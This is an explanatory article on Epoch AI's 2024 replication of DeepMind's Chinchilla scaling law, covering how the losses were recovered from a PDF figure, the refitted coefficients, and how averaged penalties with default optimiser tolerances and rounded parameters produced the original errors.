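# Epoch AI's replication of the Chinchilla scaling law

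## What the Chinchilla paper estimated and how

The Chinchilla scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a language model will predict text, given the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind presented it in March 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study of how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more data. They estimated the best division in three ways, then tested their answer by building Chinchilla, the model that gives the law its name. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* that one of the three estimates contained a faulty fit.

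### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss (L) is the average, over many positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed loss on the training text. Training loss normally makes a model look better than it is, but none of their runs used up the collection of text, so each passage was new to the model.

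N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute in FLOPs, meaning single arithmetic operations, and is approximately 6ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the 6. Running one token forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in more detail for six model sizes, their totals came within about 10 percent of 6ND.

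A developer usually knows its compute budget in advance, as a number of chips for a number of weeks, and can train its largest model only once. With C fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any new compute should go into model size. With ten times the budget, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this advice when they built models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

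### The experiment and its three approaches

The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, declines over a run, and the team matched the length of that decline to the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. According to DeepMind, losses measured partway through such a schedule make short runs look worse than they would with a matched schedule, and this helped lead Kaplan's team towards models that were too large.

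Approach 1 holds the model size fixed and varies the length of training. The team trained each model size four times, with training lengths spanning a factor of 16. They smoothed the curves of loss against compute and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute. Each of these runs gives the best model size N and number of training tokens D for one compute budget C. A power law fitted to all of them gives the rate at which the best model size grows with compute.

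Approach 2 holds compute fixed. The team picked nine budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOPs, trained models of many sizes at each one, and kept only the final losses. Plotting loss against model size for a single budget gives a U-shaped curve, called an IsoFLOP curve. Models on the left are too small, and models on the right have seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine minima to estimate how fast the best model size grows with compute. The parabola is convenient, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it approximates the true curve only near the minimum.

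Approach 3 pools the final losses from the other two and fits one formula to all of them, the parametric law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

It has five numbers to estimate. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and it should correspond to the inherent unpredictability of text. A/N^α is the shortfall of a model with only N parameters, however well trained. B/D^β is the shortfall from stopping after D tokens. The split into three terms has a theoretical basis, and theory also offered a guess at the exponents, about one half each, from results on much simpler networks and on the convergence of training methods. The fitted exponents came out lower. With the rounded values that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, the law is:

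L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the law predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99 nats. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the data term. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly the same compute, and the law predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The extra data lowers the loss by 0.09 nats, while the smaller size raises it by only 0.03.

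### Deriving the best split

The parametric law also yields the best split for any budget, by school calculus. Since C = 6ND, a choice of N fixes D at C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises, so the loss has a single minimum. The slope there is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

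Moving the negative term across, multiplying both sides by N^(α+1) and dividing by βB(6/C)^β gives:

N^(α+β) = (αA/(βB))·(C/6)^β

Taking the root of order α+β then gives the best model size:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

The best amount of data follows from D = C/(6N):

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b, where b = α/(α+β) = 1 − a

Most of the practical advice depends on the exponent a. If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If a is 0.73, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated, the same increase calls for about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

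Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the best number of tokens per parameter, which varies as C^(b−a). When α and β are equal, b − a is zero and the ratio is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and attributes the nearly constant ratio to the finding that α and β are close. A rule of thumb such as "20 tokens per parameter" is possible only because the ratio barely changes with the budget. Under that rule, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so a developer can find the model size by dividing the budget by 120 and taking the square root.

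### How Approach 3 fits the law

None of this works without values for the five numbers, and estimating them takes a chain of steps.

For each run, the fit compares the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed loss, so a 1 percent error counts the same whether the loss is 2 nats or 4.

Next comes a change of variables. The optimiser adjusts log E, log A and log B in place of E, A and B, and computes the predicted log loss as

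log( exp(log E) + exp(log A − α log N) + exp(log B − β log D) )

This operation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is called log-sum-exp. Czech and colleagues give two reasons for using it: E, A and B can never be negative, and the computer does not have to work with quantities that differ by many orders of magnitude.

The Huber loss then assigns each miss z a penalty, which is z²/2 if |z| is at most a threshold δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) if it is larger. The penalty therefore grows with the square of a small miss but only linearly for a large one, which limits how much a few odd runs can shift the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, a miss of about a tenth of a percent, which makes the penalties tiny. A run that the formula misses by 1 percent contributes 0.0000095, and one that it misses by 10 percent contributes about ten times as much, whereas a squared penalty would be a hundred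 times as large. The team reported that larger thresholds made the formula overfit the small-compute runs and predict larger held-out runs badly, while smaller thresholds made no difference.

The Chinchilla team minimised the total penalty with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser. It starts from a guess, uses the slope of the penalty to choose a better one, and repeats until it meets its stopping tests. The penalty has more than one local minimum, so the result can depend on the starting point. The team therefore ran the optimiser from a grid of 4,500 starting points, combining five values each for α, β and log E with six each for log A and log B, and kept the result with the lowest penalty. The best starting point was not on the edge of the grid, which suggests that the ranges were wide enough.

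Finally, Hoffmann and colleagues used a bootstrap to compute intervals for their estimates. The usual method, described in Hesterberg's *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), is to draw n points at random with replacement from a dataset of n, so that some points appear more than once and others not at all, then recompute the estimate and repeat many times. The spread of the results approximates the spread one would see from repeating the whole experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues used a variant, sampling 80 percent of the dataset 100 times, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles, so their intervals contain the middle 80 percent of the estimates. Such an interval measures how much the answer depends on which runs were in the data. It doesn't account for error from a formula with the wrong shape or from refits that didn't reach their own best answer.

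### The estimates, and Chinchilla itself

The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, with their intervals, were these:

| Source of the estimate | a (growth of model size) | Interval for a | b (growth of data) | Interval for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 (training curves) | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 0.50 | 0.501 to 0.512 |
| Approach 2 (IsoFLOP curves) | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 0.51 | 0.483 to 0.529 |
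| Approach 3 (parametric law) | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 0.54 | 0.542 to 0.543 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | – | 0.27 | – |

Three of the point estimates fall a hair outside their own intervals, and they do so in the original too.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the three approaches as agreeing that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. The approaches agree less closely on actual model sizes. At Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOPs, Approach 1 gave an optimal size of 67 billion parameters, Approach 2 gave 63 billion and Approach 3 gave 40 billion. At that budget, a model with 40 billion parameters would train on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter, compared with about 22 per parameter for the other two estimates.

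Hoffmann et al. noticed the gap. In their explanation, the parametric law fitted the low-compute runs less well and the Huber loss treated those runs as outliers, so the fit relied more on the high-compute runs. In the high-compute runs, the best model size seemed to grow a little more slowly than a pure power law would predict, which lowered the projected optimal size.

To test the prediction, the team trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. They had estimated the best size at between 40 and 70 billion parameters and chose the upper end for data and computing efficiency. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly, against 60.0 percent for Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for its compute budget, but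 much weaker evidence about where the optimum lies, since nobody trained a comparable model of another size, such as 40 billion parameters, at that scale.

### Why others reused Approach 3

Approach 2 is arguably the most widely used way to find the exponents, according to Czech and colleagues, who list Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. But Approaches 1 and 2 give only the best model for a compute budget, not the loss of any other model. The parametric law gives a loss for every pair of N and D, and Besiroglu and colleagues consider it the most useful of the three for that reason.

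The difference matters because developers often have good reason to depart from the optimum. A company that will serve a model to millions of users pays more per query if the model is larger, so it may prefer to train a smaller model for longer than would be optimal for the training budget alone. To work out how much longer, it has to estimate the loss away from the optimum. Sardana and Frankle used the law to do this in 2023, and because they ran no training experiments of their own for the estimate, they used DeepMind's five published numbers unchanged. Other researchers used the numbers to weigh a model's loss against the carbon emissions of training it, or to choose the size of a small open model. A widely read blog post used them to argue that developers might run out of text.

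Some researchers used the formula but fitted it themselves. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) needed coefficients for C4, a public collection of web text, but Hoffmann and colleagues had published only the exponents for it. The paper set α equal to β, in line with those exponents, and refitted the law to DeepMind's C4 runs. For Gopher's compute budget, the refitted law gave an optimum of 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's proportions.

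*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) still describes Approach 3 as the standard way to fit a scaling law and its formula as arguably the most popular one. Epoch AI had also used the original numbers, both to estimate an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers and to study the trade-off between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it.

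## Epoch's reconstruction of the data and its new fit

The gap between Approach 3 and the other two approaches widens with model size. In a table in the Chinchilla paper's appendix, Approach 2 gives 1.7 trillion training tokens for a model with 67 billion parameters, and Approach 3 gives 4.1 trillion. For 10 trillion parameters, the figures are 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion. The formula might have the wrong shape, as the Chinchilla team's own explanation implied, or something might have gone wrong when they fitted it. To find out which, someone had to fit the formula again, which required the loss of each run.

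### Reading the losses off a figure

Besiroglu and colleagues took the losses from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. Each circle is one training run, with compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and loss shown by colour. DeepMind had saved the plot as vector graphics, so the PDF contains the coordinates and colour of every circle. The Epoch team converted the PDF to SVG, a text format that lists each shape in a drawing, and wrote a program that went through each circle.

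Epoch's researchers matched the drawing's coordinates to the axis labels, then read C and N from each circle's position. The plot has no axis for training tokens, but D follows from D = C/(6N). They recovered the loss from the colour bar beside the plot, which runs from 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale. Their program read the bar from top to bottom, paired each shade with a loss according to its height, and then looked up the shade of each circle.

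The colour bar has 256 shades, which limits the precision of a recovered loss to about 0.01. On a logarithmic scale, each shade covers about 0.36 percent of the loss, so even a perfect reading can be off by 0.18 percent. This exceeds the 0.1 percent threshold at which the Huber loss switches from squaring an error to penalising it linearly, so the colour bar adds noticeable scatter to the fit. There is no obvious reason for this scatter to favour one set of coefficients over another, and its main effect should be to make Epoch's estimates less certain.

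The program recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs DeepMind reported. Five of them looked odd. They sit in a column of points near 10^19 FLOPs, where some of the larger models have losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. At that compute budget, this means models of at least 2 billion parameters trained on about 800 million tokens or fewer, well below the minimum of 5 billion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues gave. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the high losses and left the five runs out of their main fit, which uses the other 240. They reported that including the five would not materially change their conclusion that the original law fitted badly. The formula itself seemed to work poorly only for these five runs.

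### A dispute over the vertical axis

The weakest step in the extraction was reading the model sizes. The vertical axis has labels but no tick marks, so the Epoch team assumed that the middle of each label lined up with its value. Derek Jones, who blogs about software engineering data, used Epoch's released data and code to check this step in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024). He worked from the drawing instructions in the PDF. His compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10 percent.

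Jones had used two reference points: the top edge of the plot, which he took to be 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line next to the label for 40 billion. Two points determine the scale of a logarithmic axis, and with these a tenfold change in model size should cover 98.6 units of the drawing, but the label positions in Epoch's code were 97.4 units apart. He concluded that Epoch had misjudged the height of the lettering and so misplaced the labels.

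Jones published this and wrote to Besiroglu and Erdil. Besiroglu replied that the dashed line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, since it marks the best model for Gopher's budget and 40 billion is a rounded figure. Jones then checked the plot's companion panel, which has model size on its horizontal axis, and put the line at 39.554 billion. He noted that this small change is enough to produce the 10 percent difference. It also brings the spacing back to 97.4 units, the value in Epoch's code. The evidence now favours Epoch's original label positions, although Jones's post still includes his description of them as an error and the "corrected" fit he made with the line at exactly 40 billion.

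That fit still shows how much a 10 percent error in model size would have mattered. When Jones refitted the law directly, A rose from 514.0 to 548.5 and neither exponent changed at two decimal places. In a second comparison using the bootstrap, α fell from 0.35 to 0.33, E fell from 1.82 to 1.80, and β stayed at 0.37. These shifts are about one standard error or less. A 10 percent error in the model-size axis could not have produced the difference between Epoch's law and DeepMind's, which is mostly in E and β.

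### The new coefficients

For the fit itself, Besiroglu and colleagues followed DeepMind's recipe, with the same formula, the same Huber threshold and the same grid of starting points. They obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They compared it with the original law, for which they had found more precise values in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source file:

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

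| Quantity | Original law, unrounded | Epoch's law | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

(Epoch's own table gives 0.454 for the original a, but the two exponents beside it give 0.456.)

These numbers come from the second version of the paper, dated 16 May 2024. The first version, from April, printed A as 514.0 and B as 2115.2 in its formula, and its estimate of the best ratio was 25.6 tokens per parameter, rather than around 20. In that version, Epoch also compared its fit with DeepMind's published coefficients, which were rounded, and this made the original law look worse than it was.

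The two laws give nearly the same predictions for small models. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of DeepMind's experiments, both predict a loss of 2.53 nats, of which about 0.36 comes from the model's limited size. In the original law, 1.69 nats of the rest are permanent and 0.48 come from the limited amount of training text, while in Epoch's law these figures are 1.82 and 0.36.

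For Chinchilla itself, the original law predicts a loss of 1.92 nats and Epoch's predicts 1.97. Unlimited model size and data would lower the loss by a further 0.16 nats under Epoch's law, compared with 0.23 under the original. If Epoch's coefficients are right, forecasts based on the old ones were too optimistic about the returns from much larger training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues warned that many results based on the old coefficients, including some of Epoch's, might need revision.

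Taken one at a time, the differences in E (p = 2.6×10^−6) and β (p = 1.1×10^−4) are statistically significant. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the original value were correct.) The differences in A, B and α are not, even though B is five times as large in Epoch's law. If β goes up a little, B has to go up a lot to keep the predicted losses close to the data, so the data alone can't determine B very precisely, and its standard error is more than half its value.

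Because the coefficients move together like this, Besiroglu and colleagues also tested all five at once. They drew 4,000 bootstrap samples of 240 runs each, with replacement, and refitted the law to every one. For these refits they used BFGS, a close relative of DeepMind's optimiser, which reached very nearly the best fit without a grid of starting points. The 4,000 results gave them a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each coefficient varies and how it varies with the others. If μ stands for the original coefficients and ν for Epoch's, with A, B and E as logarithms, the test statistic is

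(μ − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − ν)

This is a squared distance that gives more weight to differences in directions where the refits varied little. If the original coefficients were correct and the 240 runs were a random sample of DeepMind's data, the squared distance should follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. The p-value was below 10^−48, or below 10^−35 when the bootstrap samples included the five unusual runs.

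A figure like 10^−48 can't be taken literally, because it depends on the bell curve holding far out in the tails, where 4,000 refits provide no information, and on the plotted runs being a fair sample of all the runs, which Epoch had no way to check. But the result could be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude and still be evidence against the original coefficients. Epoch's law also fitted the points better than the original in a separate comparison of likelihoods.

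### How many runs the printed interval would need

The other complaint concerned the uncertainty that DeepMind had reported, and this one needs hardly any of the reconstructed data. For the exponent a, Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80 percent interval from 0.454 to 0.455, which is 0.001 wide. Epoch's standard error for a is 0.018. On a normal curve, the middle 80 percent extends 1.28 standard errors to each side, so Epoch's interval has a width of

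2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.046

Epoch's confidence interval is 46 times as wide as DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 46 times narrower requires 46², or 2,116, times as many runs. Epoch used 240 runs, so matching DeepMind's interval would take about 508,000, whereas DeepMind had somewhere over 400.

Besiroglu and colleagues mistakenly give the total as 600,000. They round the factor of 46 up to 50 in one sentence, which makes the multiplier 2,500, but then write the product as 240 × 2,116 = 600,000. That product is about 508,000, while 240 × 2,500 is 600,000. The abstract's "over 600,000 experiments" is therefore too high, but the argument doesn't depend on the difference. It also holds if the interval was wider than reported. DeepMind rounded the endpoints to three decimals, so the true width could have been nearly 0.002, which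 would still require about 128,000 runs.

DeepMind's version of the bootstrap could explain a small part of the 46-fold gap. If the team drew its 80 percent samples without replacement, any two samples would share most of their runs, and the intervals would be about half as wide as those from the usual method.

A more serious possibility was that DeepMind had used more data than it said. A training run produces a loss at every step, and including thousands of these intermediate losses per run would make the dataset look enormous. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that they had used only final losses, and losses from early in a run would have been too high to use. Using only losses from near the end of each run might have avoided that problem. But losses from the same run resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand separate runs.

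Besiroglu and colleagues put numbers on this. Suppose there were 500 runs with 1,000 losses each, and a correlation of 0.5 between losses from the same run. The effective number of observations is then

500,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 1,000

A thousand observations would make Epoch's interval about half as wide, which is still far wider than the one the Chinchilla paper reported. The Epoch team showed that the reported interval was wrong without knowing the cause. After their first version appeared, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors traced the error to an optimiser that had stopped too early.

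DeepMind's results from the other approaches look much more like Epoch's. The interval for a was 0.014 wide in Approach 1 and 0.072 wide in Approach 2. Epoch's 80 percent interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.54 and overlaps both.

### What the new law recommends

In practice, developers need to know how many tokens to use per parameter, and Chinchilla's compute budget is a good test case. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C = 6ND gives 5.88×10^23 FLOPs, and C/6 is 9.8×10^22. The best model size for this budget is G·(C/6)^a, as before.

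With Epoch's coefficients, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9. Their ratio is 0.220, and raising it to the power 1/(α+β), or 1/0.7136, gives G = 0.120. Then:

N_opt = 0.120 × (9.8×10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 73 billion parameters

D_opt = 9.8×10^22 / N_opt ≈ 1.34 trillion tokens

That is about 18 tokens per parameter, and very close to the model DeepMind built. With the unrounded original coefficients, G is 1.30 and a is 0.4565, which gives 41 billion parameters and 2.41 trillion tokens, or about 59 per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues describe the two recommendations as around 20 and approximately 70. The figure of 20 is a fair rounding, but 70 is a bit high for this budget, as the original law reaches it only at about seven times as much compute.

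Unlike the original law, the refitted law agrees with Approaches 1 and 2 and with Chinchilla. This is the best reason to think that the formula had a suitable shape. Epoch fitted the same formula to part of the same data, and the disagreement that the Chinchilla team had attributed to curvature disappeared.

If Epoch's law is right, a developer who followed the old coefficients at this budget would have trained a model a little over half the ideal size, with a loss only about 0.003 nats above the best possible. With the best ratio of tokens to parameters, the developer could have reached the same loss using 11 percent less compute. The difference in loss is small because, near the optimum, trading parameters for tokens barely changes the loss. This also makes the best ratio hard to measure, since runs on either side of it end up with almost the same loss.

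The two laws' recommended ratios of tokens to parameters move further apart as compute budgets grow. Under the original law, the optimal ratio rises by about 22 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 92 at 10^26 FLOPs. Under Epoch's law, it falls by about 6 percent per tenfold increase, to about 16 at 10^26. But the standard error of 0.018 on a is large enough that the true ratio could just as well be constant or rising slowly. Besiroglu and colleagues give a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOPs. This range includes the familiar 20 and excludes the original law's 92, but it is still wide, corresponding to models of about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

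## The cause: early stopping and rounded parameters

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, explained the error on Twitter within a month of Epoch's first version. His team had averaged the Huber penalties over the training runs instead of summing them. The average was so small that the optimiser, L-BFGS-B, met its stopping criteria before reaching the best fit, in both the main fit and the bootstrap. Besiroglu and colleagues included his explanation in the second version of their paper, in May 2024. They also reported that DeepMind had rounded the printed coefficients too heavily, an error they had found in the meantime.

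In an online discussion, a member of the Epoch team wrote that they could reproduce DeepMind's law exactly by repeating its mistake of averaging the penalties and leaving the optimiser on its default settings. The comment gave no numbers. But a poor reconstruction of the data would be unlikely to produce the same five coefficients, so the result supports both Borgeaud's explanation and Epoch's reading of the figure.

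In 2026, outside researchers still had only the figures to work from. Sun and Xiao (2026) note in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* that DeepMind never released a table of the individual runs behind its IsoFLOP curves. In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei used 123 runs that Epoch had digitised, even though Frei works at Google DeepMind. Neither paper cites a corrected fit from the Chinchilla team.

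### What the rounding did

The Chinchilla paper prints β as 0.28, while the comments in its source file give 0.2849. The difference looks negligible, but β is an exponent on a number in the billions. At 10^11 tokens, the printed value multiplies the data term by

D^0.2849 / D^0.28 = (10^11)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13

This raises the term by 13 percent, from 0.30 to 0.34 nats. Rounding α from 0.3392 to 0.34 lowers the size term, but only by about 2 percent for a model with 10 billion parameters. Overall, the printed law predicts losses that are too high, by about 0.05 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

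The rounding also makes extra data look more valuable than it is. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the optimal ratio is about 59 training tokens per parameter with the unrounded coefficients and 93 with the printed ones. The printed coefficients make αA 138.2 and βB 115.0, so G is 1.34 and a is 0.4516, which gives a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 3.0 trillion tokens. At 10^26 FLOPs, the optimal ratio is about 92 with the unrounded coefficients and 153 with the printed ones.

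The rounding does not seem to have affected DeepMind's own projections. For Gopher's budget, the Chinchilla paper gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters under Approach 3. The unrounded law also gives 40 billion, whereas the printed law gives 32 billion. The rounding mainly affected people who copied the coefficients from the paper.

Besiroglu and colleagues separated the two errors by comparing likelihoods. They turned the Huber penalty into a probability distribution for the gaps between predicted and reconstructed losses, fitted its width separately for each law, and calculated how probable the 240 reconstructed losses were under each. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit, and each extra point multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7.

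These scores translate into average errors. With the fitted widths, the distribution is almost exactly a two-sided exponential, for which the log-likelihood of n runs is −n(ln(2m) + 1), where m is the average size of a miss in the logarithm of the loss. Solving for m gives:

| Law | Log-likelihood | Average miss | Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 562 | 1.8% | 93 |
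| Original, unrounded | 838 | 0.56% | 59 |
| Epoch's fit | 880 | 0.47% | 18 |

Restoring the missing digits improves the log-likelihood by 276 points, and refitting the law adds another 42. (With the five unusual runs included, the gains are 183 and 43.) Rounding therefore caused most of the visible misfit, but the 42-point gain is still far larger than chance would produce (p ≈ 10^−16). Early stopping distorted the recommended ratio more than rounding did, since restoring the digits lowers the ratio by about a third and refitting lowers it by more than two-thirds.

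Rounding β alone pushes nearly all the predictions in the same direction, so the error is obvious in a plot of the residuals. But the optimiser had stopped at values of β and B whose errors largely cancel within the range of the experiments. These errors stop cancelling for larger models, which are the ones developers want to plan.

### How the optimiser stopped too soon

The average and the sum of the penalties have their minimum at the same coefficients, and L-BFGS-B takes practically the same steps towards it in either case. Averaging caused a problem only because it changed when the optimizer stopped.

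Mlodozeniec and Frei describe it as common practice to run this optimiser from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, with its default settings. According to the documentation for SciPy's *minimize(method=’L-BFGS-B’)*, the search ends as soon as it meets either of these tests:

- Progress: (f_k − f_(k+1)) / max(|f_k|, |f_(k+1)|, 1) ≤ 2.2×10^−9
- Slope: max |g_i| ≤ 10^−5

Here f_k is the objective's value after k steps, and g_i is the objective's slope with respect to coefficient i. SciPy's documentation describes the progress test's default as giving "moderate accuracy".

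The progress test measures relative improvement, which does not depend on the scale of the objective, only when the objective is at least 1. Below that, the denominator is fixed at 1, so the test measures absolute improvement. The Huber penalties in this fit are far below 1.

The average misses in the table show roughly how this affected DeepMind's fit. On Epoch's 240 runs, the average penalty is about 5.1×10^−6 for the unrounded original law and about 4.2×10^−6 for the best fit, so the optimiser could still have lowered it by about 9×10^−7. The search ends when a single step lowers the average by less than 2.2×10^−9, so it could stop with about 400 times that amount left to gain. If the team had added up the 240 penalties instead of averaging them, the remaining gain would have been 2.2×10^−4, nearly 100,000 times the tolerance.

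The slope test is just as easy to pass. Moving from DeepMind's coefficients to Epoch's means raising log B by 1.62 and making much smaller changes to the other four, a total distance of about 1.64. If the average penalty falls by 9×10^−7 over that distance, its average slope in that direction is 5.5×10^−7, far below the limit of 10^−5. For the summed penalty, the slope is 1.3×10^−4, 13 times the limit, so the search would continue. The real path is curved and its slope varies, so these figures only illustrate the problem. The penalty changes very little on the way to the best fit, and averaging made the slope small enough for the search to stop early.

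The published coefficients may show where the search began. In the original law, log A is 6.01, log B is 6.02 and log E is 0.53. In Epoch's fit, log A is 6.18 and log B is 7.64. DeepMind's grid of starting points included 5 for both log A and log B, and 0.5 for log E. The original values of log A and log B are nearly equal, as one would expect if both had started from 5 and moved only a short way, although a search from another starting point could also have ended there.

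Summing the penalties instead of averaging them makes the tests stricter but doesn't guarantee a good fit, since the sum here is also well below 1. A more direct remedy is to tighten the tolerances or multiply the objective by a large constant. The risky combination of averaged penalties and default tolerances is still in use. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the law this way to four datasets, including Epoch's, and found objectives 2 to 180 percent above the true minimum. By the same measure, DeepMind's unrounded law was about 20 percent above the best fit to Epoch's data. Their figures also include other failures, such as too coarse a grid of starting points, so they don't show how much early stopping contributed.

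### Why the intervals came out narrow

Early stopping also explains the impossibly precise estimate of a. A bootstrap measures uncertainty only if the optimiser reaches the best fit for each resample. If every refit starts from the same place and stops after moving slightly, the estimates will be nearly identical whatever the resample contains. Their spread then reflects how far the optimiser moved and is a poor measure of the uncertainty in the coefficients.

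The shape of the law makes the estimate of *a* especially prone to this. β and log B have to rise together to keep the predictions close to the data, so β can hardly change if log B barely changes. At 10^11 tokens, changing β alone by 0.001 changes the data term by 2.5 percent. The same is true of α and log A. Refits in which log A and log B barely change will therefore return almost the same exponents, and almost the same *a* = β/(α+β). They would produce a narrow interval for *a*, such as 0.454 to 0.455.

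Sun and Xiao checked the width of the interval using more precise data. They wrote a program that reads plotted values from the drawing instructions in a PDF, and used it to recover 115 runs from DeepMind's plot of the IsoFLOP curves. Loss has its own axis in that plot, so the program did not have to infer it from one of 256 colours. The PDF stores the positions of the points very precisely. The main source of error is converting those positions to values using the axis labels, which typically limits the results to three or four significant figures.

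Sun and Xiao followed DeepMind's bootstrap procedure but refitted each resample independently. They obtained an interval for a that was about 0.045 wide, with a central estimate of about 0.50. Epoch's interval was 0.046 wide, so noise from reading colours is very unlikely to explain its width. The close match is partly luck, because the two teams used different numbers of runs and resampled them differently.

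Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval, by starting each refit from the single converged fit to the full data, which they describe as a common shortcut. Their explanation overlaps with Borgeaud's but is not the same. The shortcut narrows the interval only if the refits also stop early, or otherwise stay near their starting point instead of reaching each resample's own best fit. Epoch's bootstrap also used no grid of starting points, but its intervals were wide because the optimiser converged.

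The shortcut also doesn't explain the location of DeepMind's interval. Refits that stay close to a converged fit would give a narrow interval around 0.50, but DeepMind's was around 0.454. Borgeaud's account is the better explanation because it explains both the width and the location, since the main fit had stopped early too. Epoch's reproduction of the published law also supports it. DeepMind may have used a shared starting point as well, but it can't have been the converged fit that Sun and Xiao used.

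### Work that used the old coefficients

Sardana and Frankle's 2023 analysis of how to train models that will serve many users relied on DeepMind's coefficients. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, the later conference version by Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), cites Epoch's findings on the rounding and the narrow intervals, but its main analysis still uses the values from the Chinchilla paper. By then the team had trained 47 models of their own and fitted the law to them, with quite different results, but they used those fits to study very long training runs rather than to update the main analysis.

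Sardana and colleagues' argument still holds after the correction, though the numbers change. They minimise the total compute for training and serving, 6ND + 2N × (tokens served), while holding the loss fixed. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. They recommend a model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28 percent of the compute.

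With Epoch's coefficients, the same calculation gives a model of about 12 billion parameters, trained on about 4.2 times as much data, and a saving of about 43 percent. The saving is larger because the 30-billion-parameter model now needs only about 0.6 trillion training tokens, so serving is a larger share of its total cost. But the smaller model would train on about 200 tokens per parameter, and Sardana and colleagues found that a law fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimates the benefit of much longer training. The actual saving is therefore probably less than 43 percent.

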